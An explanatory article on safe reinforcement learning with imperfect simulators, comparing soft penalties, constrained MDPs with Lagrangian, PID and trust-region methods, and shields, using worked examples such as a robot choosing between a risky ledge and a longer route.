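# Soft penalties, hard constraints and shields in reinforcement learning with imperfect simulators

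## What are soft penalties, hard constraints and shields?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent might steer a drone, balance a walking robot or run the cooling of a data centre. After it acts, it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result, and it adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the agent's behaviour. For example, a drone delivering a parcel should not hit a building on the way. Soft penalties, hard constraints and shields are ways of imposing such limits.

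The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that bears on the future. For a walking robot, the state has to include the speeds of the joints as well as their angles. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it may pick at random with set probabilities.

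An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. As *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a steady reward in a task without end could otherwise add up to infinity. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 100. The same policy can earn different returns in different episodes by chance, so ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return. The average return of a policy π is called its expected return, written R(π).

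A cost is a number, separate from the reward, that records violations of a limit. For example, it can be 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, discounted in the same way as the reward unless the text says otherwise.

Finding a good policy takes many episodes, and most of the early ones go badly, which is the main reason training happens in simulators. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that training on real hardware requires expensive robots and people standing by, and that much of the work is hard to automate. Simulated robots run faster than real time, and a graphics processor can run thousands of them at once. They can also fall over without breaking anything, which matters because an agent learns what an action does partly by trying it. Policies trained in simulators have guided four-legged robots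 over difficult terrain and beaten human champions at drone racing.

A simulator replaces the real transition probabilities P with an approximation P̂. A hat marks quantities from the simulator, so R̂(π) and Ĉ(π) are the return and cost of a policy π in simulation. The approximation is never exact. Simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid and simplify friction and contact. They also rarely model the battery. On a real robot, the battery's voltage can drop under load, and the motors then deliver less torque than they did in simulation.

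Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this reality gap, the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, the difference between R̂(π) and R(π) for a given policy. A simulator can have many errors without hurting a policy that never depends on the parts it gets wrong. Training can also steer a policy towards those parts if they give high reward, which is known as model exploitation. For safety, the important quantity is C(π) − Ĉ(π), the amount by which a policy's real violations exceed its simulated ones.

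### Where the limit acts

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, sorts the field into methods that shape the reward, add a second cost function to the optimisation problem, or block actions at runtime.

A soft penalty changes the reward. The designer picks a weight λ and trains the policy to maximise

R(π) − λC(π).

The weight λ sets how much extra return justifies one more violation. At λ = 50, one more expected violation is worth accepting whenever it brings in more than 50 of extra return. The formula doesn't specify how many violations are tolerable, so the number that remains after training is an indirect result of the choice of λ. For this reason, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed penalties for requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable. They argue that lowering the weight relaxes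 the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. They don't object to penalties for actual preferences, such as a mild wish for smoother motion.

A constraint leaves the reward alone and narrows the choice of policies. The problem becomes

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a budget in the same units as the cost. An MDP with such a budget is a constrained MDP. A policy that goes over budget is inadmissible, however large its return. A common way to solve the problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm raises while the cost is above d and lowers while it is below. The calculation therefore looks a lot like a soft penalty from the inside. The difference is that the designer states d and the algorithm searches for λ, where with a fixed penalty the designer states λ and finds out afterwards what d was.

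A shield is a separate component between the policy and the environment, which control engineers call a safety filter. It can leave both the reward and the optimisation problem unchanged. The policy proposes an action, and the shield checks it against a model of what could follow, then either allows it or substitutes another. Some shields instead give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. The check has to look ahead, so a shield for a drone in gusty wind must stop it from flying into a wall and also from entering a narrow gap where no later manoeuvre could guarantee that it avoids the wall.

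### What "hard" can mean

Strictly, a hard constraint is a limit that no amount of reward may outweigh and that applies at every step or with a stated probability. A constrained MDP meets only the first condition. It rules out any policy that exceeds its budget, whatever the return, but the budget limits an average. Usage of the term therefore varies. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, put Lagrange-multiplier methods at the soft end of their scale, beside reward penalties, and reserve the hard end for methods that keep the system inside a safe set throughout. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), other surveys sort constraints into cumulative and instantaneous ones instead.

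So the claim that a robot "satisfies a hard constraint" is ambiguous. The limit may hold at every step or only on average, it may or may not have held during training, and it may hold in the real world or only in the simulator.

A limit on average damage can allow some episodes to go far over it, as an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If only the average has to stay at 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. It earns the same reward on average, but about one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in six ends with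 10 units or more. The average limit allows this spread but does not require it, since the policy that goes left exactly five times also satisfies the limit.

There are several other versions between these two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The table combines these into five, because counting visits to unsafe states is one way to define a cost, and because a limit on each step can be constant or change over time, like the speed limit along a road.

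| Form of the limit | What has to hold | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average total over episodes stays within d | Single episodes far above d |
| Chance constraint | The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most δ | Failures of any length in a share δ of episodes |
| Expected cost at each step | At every time step, the average cost is within that step's limit | Bad episodes that good ones offset at the same step |
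| Total cost with probability one | Every episode's total stays within d | Violations until the episode has used up its budget |
| Cost at each step with probability one | Every step of every episode is within the limit | Nothing above the limit |

Constrained-MDP algorithms mostly work with expected total cost, which has the same mathematical form as the expected return. Engineers often care more about the chance constraint, which a limit on expected cost can enforce. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding that number to 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain one.

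*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to turn a probability limit into a cost limit. In an episode of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, these costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the probability of failure at or below δ.

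The guarantee holds in only one direction, and the paper notes that the two limits are not equivalent. Suppose a robot falls in 1% of its episodes and then lies on the ground for 100 steps. It meets a 5% limit on the probability of failure, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, twenty times the allowed 0.05, so it fails the cost limit. Discounting can make the cost limit too lenient, because later failures count for less. At γ = 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts for about a twentieth of a fall at the start. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the amount by which the failure probability can exceed δ as a result shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. A tighter cost limit removes this excess entirely but makes the policy more cautious.

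A finished policy may respect a limit that its earlier versions broke thousands of times during training. Some violations are almost inevitable with a Lagrange multiplier, which typically starts at zero, as Ramirez and colleagues describe, and rises in response to violations, so the limit has no effect until the agent breaks it. A shield can be in place from the first step. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to deliver parcels by drone on a grid shared with a second drone, which the shield's model assumed was trying to hit it. An agent trained with only a negative reward for collisions eventually learned to avoid them, while the shielded agent never collided during training or afterwards.

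Violating the limit during training hurts nobody in a simulator, but it is much more serious when the agent learns on a real system. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as fields where researchers want the limit to hold at every step, even while the agent is still learning.

If the optimisation works, a policy trained under a constraint in simulation satisfies Ĉ(π) ≤ d. Whether it also satisfies C(π) ≤ d depends on the real world, and further optimisation in the same simulator cannot settle that. A shield has a similar problem because it judges actions by a model, even when it runs on the real robot and intercepts real actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not protect against reaching it. A shield also cannot ensure that the robot's vision system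 has recognised an obstacle correctly.

It helps to know how a simulator is wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes errors in the dynamics, where the simulated robot responds differently to the same command, from gaps in coverage, where training left out starting positions, objects or tasks that the robot later meets. It also identifies errors in the definition of success. A simulator might credit a robot with inserting a part because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. A cost can be badly defined in the same way. If the simulator counts a fall only when the robot's body touches the ground, it records no violation when the robot ends up hanging by one leg. Replaying identical commands in the simulator and on the hardware exposes errors in the dynamics. Detecting a badly defined cost requires comparing what the simulator recorded with what physically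 happened.

### The ledge example

We can compare the methods on the same small example, using invented numbers. A robot can reach its goal by two routes. One runs along a narrow ledge and earns a reward of 10. The other is longer and earns 6, but the robot never falls on it. The simulator overstates the ledge's grip and so understates the risk there, but it is accurate about everything else.

| Route | Reward | Chance of a fall in the simulator | Real chance of a fall |
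|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Long route | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A fall has a cost of 1 and does not change the reward. Each episode is a single choice of route, with no discounting, so a policy is fully described by q, the probability of taking the ledge. Its expected return is R(π) = 6 + 4q in both the simulator and reality. Its expected cost is Ĉ(π) = 0.01q in the simulator and C(π) = 0.10q in reality. The only action a shield could block is the step onto the ledge.

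## How large must a penalty be to enforce a limit?

On the real ledge, a policy that takes the ledge with probability q scores 6 + 4q − 0.10λq under a soft penalty with weight λ. The score changes with q at a rate of 4 − 0.10λ, so the best policy always takes the ledge if λ is below 40 and always takes the long route if λ is above 40. This critical weight is the ledge's extra reward, 4, divided by its extra risk, 0.10. Using the simulator's risk of 0.01 would put it at 400. Every weight above 40 leads to the same policy, so here a large enough soft penalty works as well as a ban.

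Most tasks involve a long series of decisions, and the mistake that makes failure unavoidable can come well before the failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when a finite penalty is still enough to enforce the limit.

### The viability kernel and the threshold

The analysis starts from a set of failure states, such as all the states in which a robot is lying on the ground. From some states outside this set, failure is already unavoidable. For example, a car doing 100 km/h five metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but it cannot brake in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, so a policy that must never fail must never leave the kernel.

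The constrained task is to maximise return over policies that stay in the kernel. The penalised task allows every policy, but failure ends the episode and subtracts λ from the return, discounted to the time of failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that if every doomed state leads to failure within some fixed number of steps T, whatever the agent does, then there is a finite threshold λ*. For any λ above λ*, every optimal policy for the penalised task is safe from every state in the kernel and also optimal for the constrained task.

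The proof compares the best possible result of leaving the kernel with the worst possible result of staying. An agent that leaves earns at most R_out on that step. It can then collect at most R_doom per step until it fails, and the penalty costs it at least γᵀλ. An agent that stays earns at least R_in, and from the next state it can still get at least V_min, which is the best safe return from the worst state in the kernel. Leaving is therefore the worse choice whenever

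R_out + γ[R_doom(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀλ] < R_in + γV_min.

Solving for λ gives the threshold:

λ* = [R_doom(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ.

The first term in the bracket is the most reward an agent can collect before it fails, once it can no longer avoid failure. The second is the largest immediate gain from leaving the kernel, and the third is what the agent gives up by leaving. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for the discounting of a penalty that may arrive T steps late. Policies that stay in the kernel never incur the penalty, so its size can't change which of them is best, and in theory setting it too high does no harm.

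A short-sighted agent needs a much larger penalty because it discounts future failures more heavily. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe value is 0 and failure is at most 10 steps away. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can no longer avoid failure can collect up to 10.47, and the second term adds 1.01. Dividing the total by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 gives a threshold of about 12.7. At γ = 0.5, the total is only about 4, but a penalty ten steps away counts for 1/1,024 of its size, so the threshold is about 4,095.

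Looking further ahead can also raise the threshold. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and the worst safe state is one where even the best safe policy loses 1 at every step for ever, perhaps because the robot is charged for energy. Failing ends the episode and stops these losses, which makes failure attractive to an agent that cares about the distant future. The formula gives these thresholds for T = 10:

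| Discount factor γ | Rewards from 0 to 1, worst safe value 0 | Rewards from −1 to 1, worst safe state loses 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,095 | 8,191 |
| 0.9 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| 0.99 | 12.7 | 124 |
| 0.999 | 12.1 | 1,023 |

The formula gives a penalty that is always sufficient, but a smaller one may be enough. This is because the formula compares the most reward an agent could collect when it is bound to violate the limit with the least it could collect while staying safe, and an agent may never have to choose between those two outcomes.

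The penalty needed depends heavily on the reward, as Massiani and colleagues show with a simplified satellite that has a thruster and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They divided its positions and speeds into a grid and computed the optimal values at γ = 0.6. When the satellite earned reward only for resting at the target position, any penalty above zero was enough, because states from which failure was unavoidable never earned any reward. When it earned a reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because a satellite moving too fast to stop could still earn reward as it passed through. A third design, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, needed a penalty of at least 136 because it gave some safe states low rewards.

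### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs a bound on the time to failure, and many standard models don't have one. In a smooth model of balance, a robot tipped slightly too far falls slowly at first, and the closer it starts to the balance point, the longer the fall takes, without limit. Massiani and colleagues argue that this is an error in such models and that real robots fall sooner. In one common model of walking, some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps. Yet in numerical studies of similar models, a walker that can avoid falling can come to a stop in two steps.

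To compute the threshold, a designer also has to know the dynamics well enough to find T and V_min, which is rarely possible for a complicated robot. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar threshold for an agent that learns its model as it goes. They treat failure as a trap in which the agent loses an amount c at every step for ever. If every doomed state fails within H steps, their lemma asks for

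c > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10, this is about 0.11 per step at γ = 0.99 and 1,023 at γ = 0.5. Added up over time with discounting, these charges come to 10.6 and 2,046. The lemma's proof counts the H steps from the fatal action, although the assumption behind it counts them from the doomed state one step later. Allowing for the extra step gives totals of 11.7 and 4,094. Each is exactly 1 below the threshold from *Safe Value Functions*, which also allows for a reward in the failure state itself.

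Thomas and colleagues assume that the learned model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent plans for the worst state in the set. Its chosen action is then safe in any state where some action still looks at least as good as earning r_min forever. The algorithm they ran is less strict. It averages over the predictions of several neural networks, because planning for the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore. It also calculates c from the rewards seen so far, so c can be too low early in training. On four simulated robots, it matched or beat the returns of four safe-learning methods that don't learn a model, and it reduced violations to a fraction of theirs, though not to zero.

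Randomness is a more basic problem, because the theorem covers only deterministic dynamics. If every action carries some chance of failure, the kernel is empty, so there are no safe states for the penalty to keep the agent in. Massiani and colleagues expect penalising failure to make the policy worse at its task in that case. Even when a completely safe option exists, the penalty needed to enforce it grows as the risk of the alternative shrinks. If the chance of falling off the ledge were one in a thousand, the critical weight would be 4,000, and at one in a million it would be 4 million.

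*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest sufficient penalty in random environments. This penalty depends on the size of the environment and on its "controllability", the smallest difference that a choice between two policies can make to the probability of reaching a safe goal. If that difference is tiny, choosing the safer policy makes the agent only slightly safer, so the penalty must be large for the choice to matter.

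Thomas and colleagues sketch another extension, in which an action counts as safe if its risk of failure can be kept below some tolerance ε. They assume that every other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least f. A larger penalty lowers the value of both kinds of action, so it helps only if it lowers the value of the dangerous ones more. Their argument guarantees this only when fγᴴ is larger than ε, which requires a clear gap in risk between safe and dangerous actions. If some dangerous action has a risk of exactly ε, f can't be larger than ε, and the argument gives no penalty threshold.

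### Policies that stay random

Many algorithms keep the policy random so that the agent continues to explore. Soft actor-critic, on which Thomas and colleagues built their method, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. The temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(value/α). This probability is never zero, however large the penalty, so the policy sometimes takes even a fatal action.

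Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that, for any tolerance δ above zero, a large enough finite penalty can still keep the probability of each kernel-leaving action at or below δ in this case. It also brings the policy as close as desired to the best policy that never leaves the kernel. In their proof, the penalty needed for a given δ rises in proportion to the temperature, but only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

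A choice between a safe action worth 0 and a fatal one worth 1 − λ shows the size of the effect. At λ = 10 and α = 1, the agent picks the fatal action about once in 8,000 choices. At α = 5 it does so 14% of the time, and the penalty must rise to 46 to bring the rate back to one in 8,000. The tolerance applies to each choice separately, so an agent that faces this choice 1,000 times in an episode, at odds of one in 8,000, has about a 12% chance of picking the fatal action at least once.

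A simple remedy after training is to switch off the randomness and always take the most probable action. The 2025 paper shows that the resulting policy is completely safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold. Training at a higher temperature also had a benefit in the paper's experiments. A simulated one-legged hopper learned without disturbances, then had random noise added to its motor commands, which range from −1 to 1. With noise of up to 0.5, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 stayed upright for the whole episode 31% of the time, compared with 92% for those trained at 0.8. At higher temperatures the agent avoids states with few safe actions, so a wrong command is less likely to cause a failure.

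### When some risk is allowed

The results so far concern limits of zero risk, or as near to zero as randomness allows. *Safe Value Functions* gives a counterexample showing that a limit that permits some risk is harder to enforce with a fixed penalty. An agent can either stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the budget for discounted risk is 0.01. According to the paper, an agent that takes the risky action with probability θ has a return and a risk of 0.1θ each, so the best policy within the budget has θ = 0.1.

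With a penalty λ that arrives one step later, the score becomes 0.1θ(1 − 0.1λ). For λ below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, which always fails, and for λ above 10 it is θ = 0, which never takes the risk. At exactly 10, every θ scores zero, so the policy we want is optimal but so is every other policy, and maximizing the score does not favor the right one.

The same is true of the ledge example. If the robot may fall in 5% of episodes, the best policy takes the ledge half the time and earns 8 on average. At λ = 40 every policy scores 6 after the penalty, and at any other weight the best policy is to take the ledge always or never. Under a limit, the best policy often mixes actions, taking the risky one just often enough to reach the limit. With a fixed penalty weight, the problem is an ordinary MDP, where a random policy is optimal only if several actions tie, and then any mix of them is equally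 good.

### Charging only for the excess

A different form of penalty breaks the tie. It charges nothing until the policy goes over budget and then charges for the excess:

R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d).

On the ledge with d = 0.05, the score rises by 4 per unit of q up to q = 0.5 and changes by 4 − 0.10κ per unit after that. For any κ above 40, the score therefore peaks at q = 0.5, which is the policy we want. Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if, at some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained problem.

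*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the penalty is exact whenever κ is larger than the problem's Lagrange multiplier, provided that the objective is concave (roughly, it curves downwards), the cost is convex (it curves upwards) and at least one solution is strictly under budget. The multiplier is the rate at which the best return would rise if the budget were loosened slightly. On the ledge, raising the budget by 0.01 allows q to rise by 0.1 and the return by 0.4, so the multiplier is 40. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains policies with the same kind of penalty and proves a similar result for several limits at once, with κ at least as large as the largest multiplier. Neural networks don't satisfy the concavity conditions of the first theorem, so training may still stop at a poor solution.

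Squaring the excess gives a smoother penalty, β max(0, C(π) − d)², but it is no longer exact. A small excess has an even smaller square, so going slightly over budget adds almost no penalty. Raising β shrinks the excess but never eliminates it. On the ledge, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the budget by 20/β when β is at least 400. With a budget of 5%, the robot falls in 7% of episodes at β = 1,000 and in 5.2% at β = 10,000.

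A drawback of the exact penalty is its sharp corner at the budget. With κ = 100, the slope of the ledge score jumps from +4 to −6 at q = 0.5. An algorithm that takes fixed-size steps along the slope will keep jumping back and forth across this point. According to *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024), the corner matters because the best policy often lies close to it, where the optimiser needs accurate gradients. The paper therefore mixes linear and quadratic terms and smooths the join.

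Both forms also depend on C(π), an average over episodes that the algorithm can only estimate. If a policy is exactly on budget, a noisy estimate will put it over budget about half the time, and the algorithm will then push it to be safer than necessary. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) identifies a related source of bias. The gradient of the penalty combines an estimate of the cost with an estimate of how the cost changes with the policy, and errors in the two can interact. Earlier methods dealt with this by, for example, collecting extra samples or averaging estimates over many updates. A penalty of λ per violation avoids the problem because the algorithm can subtract it from the reward at each step.

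### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

The theorem implies that every weight above the threshold gives the same optimal policy, but training has to find that policy from a limited number of noisy episodes. A designer who doesn't know the threshold might choose a very large penalty to be sure of exceeding it, but Massiani and colleagues warn in *Safe Value Functions* that this can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They suggest using the smallest penalty that is sufficient.

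Noise is the easiest of these problems to quantify. If a robot falls on 10% of its trips along the ledge, its penalty per trip has a standard deviation of 0.3λ, which is 15 at λ = 50 and 1,500 at λ = 5,000. Suppose the robot is learning which of two ways of walking earns more, and the difference in earnings is 1 per episode. Averaging over n episodes reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the robot needs 10,000 times as many episodes to detect the same difference with the larger penalty. The robot falls often early in training, and the noise goes away once it stops falling.

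Large penalties also make the neural network that predicts returns harder to train. Training usually minimises squared errors, so the errors on a few states with a value of −4,000 can outweigh those on the many states with values between 0 and 1. The network also generalises between similar states, so a large negative value just outside the kernel can spread to safe states nearby. The theorem relies on keeping the values inside and outside the kernel separate. *Safe Value Functions* left open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for policies represented by neural networks.

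A single penalty also has to cover very different states. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) gives each state its own multiplier in theory, and notes that this multiplier may tend to infinity for some critically dangerous states. The paper's method uses a finite penalty instead, then corrects the resulting action in a second stage.

An oversized penalty can also stop the agent from practising. Suppose a beginner earns 10 for each attempt at a task, even if it falls, and falls on half its attempts, but with practice would never fall. At λ = 15, an attempt is worth 2.5 on average, which is still better than doing nothing. At λ = 1,000, an attempt is worth −490, so the agent learns to avoid the task before it has learned to do it well. Thomas and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they fixed the penalty by hand at several levels. With higher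 penalties, the agent committed substantially fewer violations but learned to earn reward more slowly.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, some hoppers learned to stand still, collecting the reward for staying upright without moving forward. This happened at high temperatures with the penalty held fixed, so the penalty alone was not responsible. The paper attributes it to the combination of penalties and high entropy, which can make an agent avoid a task if completing it is too risky.

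Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that the penalty must be tuned carefully, because a poor choice leads to overly cautious policies or persistent violations. A Lagrange multiplier replaces this manual tuning with automatic adjustment.

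## Does constrained optimisation do better than a fixed penalty?

A fixed penalty can go from far too weak to far too strong over a narrow range of weights. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a zone smaller than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high rewards but strayed outside the zone a great deal. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward. Their constrained method took a limit on violations as input and found a suitable weight itself.

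A constrained MDP can have separate budgets for several costs. If the MDP is small and the designer knows its transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Neural-network policies need approximate methods, and the most common is the Lagrangian method.

### How the Lagrangian method works

The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording rewards and costs.
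2. Average the costs to estimate C(π).
3. Change the multiplier to max(0, λ + K(C(π) − d)), where K sets how fast it moves.
4. Adjust the policy slightly to increase R(π) − λC(π), then start again.

Suppose the ledge robot is allowed to fall in at most 0.5% of episodes, so d = 0.005. In the simulator, a robot that always takes the ledge falls in 1% of episodes, which is 0.005 above the limit. If λ starts at 0 and K is 10,000, λ rises by 50 per round. It takes eight rounds to reach 400, the weight at which both routes score the same, and the robot exceeds the limit in all of them. Once λ passes 400, the long route scores higher and the falls stop. The fall rate is then below the limit, so λ decreases until the ledge scores higher again.

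Lagrangian methods can converge to the best policy that satisfies the constraint. However, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. The policy may therefore violate the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

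Real policies change gradually, so they oscillate more smoothly than the ledge robot does. The multiplier λ rises while the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget. The penalty is strongest at that point and pushes the cost well below the budget. λ then falls until the cost climbs back to the budget, where the penalty is weakest, so the cost overshoots.

The ledge example shows why this may not die out. Suppose q rises at a rate of η(4 − 0.01λ), where η is the policy's learning rate, and λ rises at a rate of K(0.01q − 0.005). Combining the two gives

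q″ = −0.0001ηK(q − 0.5),

where q″ is the acceleration of q. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so q swings around 0.5 for ever. In other problems, curvature in the reward and the cost can act as friction, but on the ledge both are straight lines.

Control engineers call a rule that responds to the accumulated sum of past errors integral control, and they know its tendency to oscillate. Stooke and colleagues recognised the multiplier update as a rule of this kind and replaced it with PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

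λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, C − C_prev)).

Here I is the running sum of past excesses, kept at zero or above, and C_prev is the cost in the previous round. The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. On the ledge, it adds the missing friction to the equation above as the term −0.0001ηK_P·q′, where q′ is the rate of change of q. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is under budget, so it can prevent an overshoot. The integral term is still necessary because λ has to stay at 400 to hold the ledge robot at its budget, and the other two terms are zero when the excess is zero and the cost is steady.

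Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks where simulated robots move towards goals or buttons among hazards that carry a cost. The ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations for a 12-jointed walking robot at cost budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Updating the ordinary multiplier much faster also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward.

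They also addressed the controller's sensitivity to reward scale. If every reward is ten times larger, the right multiplier is also ten times larger, and a controller tuned for the old rewards responds too slowly. To fix this, they rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning on one task was then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

The advantage of PID control may depend on the task and tuning. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference in performance between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one on its tasks, even after considerable tuning.

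### Limiting each update

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among nearby policies whose estimated cost is within the budget. It calculates the multiplier from scratch for each update instead of adjusting it gradually.

The estimates come from episodes run with the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that they match the true return and cost in both value and slope at that policy. They become less accurate for policies that behave differently, so CPO searches only a trust region, the set of policies within a distance δ of the current one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, averaged over the states the current policy visits.

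On the ledge, a CPO update from q = 0.3 raises q until the simulated fall rate reaches 0.005 or the policy reaches the edge of the trust region. Once q is 0.5, it stays there, which it would not do under a fixed penalty.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

ε is the largest change, up or down, in expected future cost from any state when the agent takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the settings that Belouadah and colleagues later used for CPO, it allows an excess of about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε is above about 0.07.

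The practical algorithm also approximates the search itself, so its policy can exceed the cost limit. If no policy it can reach in one update meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, equal to a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. The margin almost fully made up for the approximation errors.

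In the CPO paper's experiments, CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit only by the end of training. Under the Lagrangian method, a four-legged robot roughly respected the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 iterations. Its costs then rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced the return.

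Later tests were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO exceeded a cost budget of 25, with final average costs of 26.9 and 27.4 on two navigation tasks and 33.3 on a third.

### Budgets of zero

A budget above zero is more suitable for motor wear than for collisions with people. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that the budget should be zero for catastrophic failures. A zero budget also makes a limit on the average cost equivalent to a limit on every step. Since costs are never negative, the average is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero.

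Both earlier methods struggle with a zero budget. The Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because the cost is never below the budget, so the result depends heavily on where the multiplier starts. CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps, which can teach the agent to avoid a situation it could have learned to handle. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which an agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one action is harmful and the other harmless. The best policy enters and takes the harmless action. CPO never raises the probability of entering, because the agent still sometimes takes the harmful action there. An agent that starts by entering half the time can therefore earn at most half the available return.

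At each update, SB-TRPO requires only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, which leaves room to improve the reward. For example, if the cost is 20 and the lowest-cost policy in the trust region would bring it down to 16, β = 0.75 requires a cost of 17 or less. Setting β = 1 gives CPO. For finite MDPs, Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method reaches the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, the highest return available at that cost. For neural networks, the algorithm calculates one step that would most improve the reward and one that would most reduce the cost, then mixes them to meet the required reduction.

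They trained the method for 20 million steps on each of seven tasks in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and set the budget of every rival method to zero. With β = 0.75, they found:

| Task | Episodes without a violation | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 0.28 | 7.5 |
| Point Push | 79% | 8.0 | 0.43 |
| Car Push | 71% | 14 | 0.53 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
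| Car Goal | 66% | 18 | 2.1 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 0.0003 | 860 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 0.87 | 49 |

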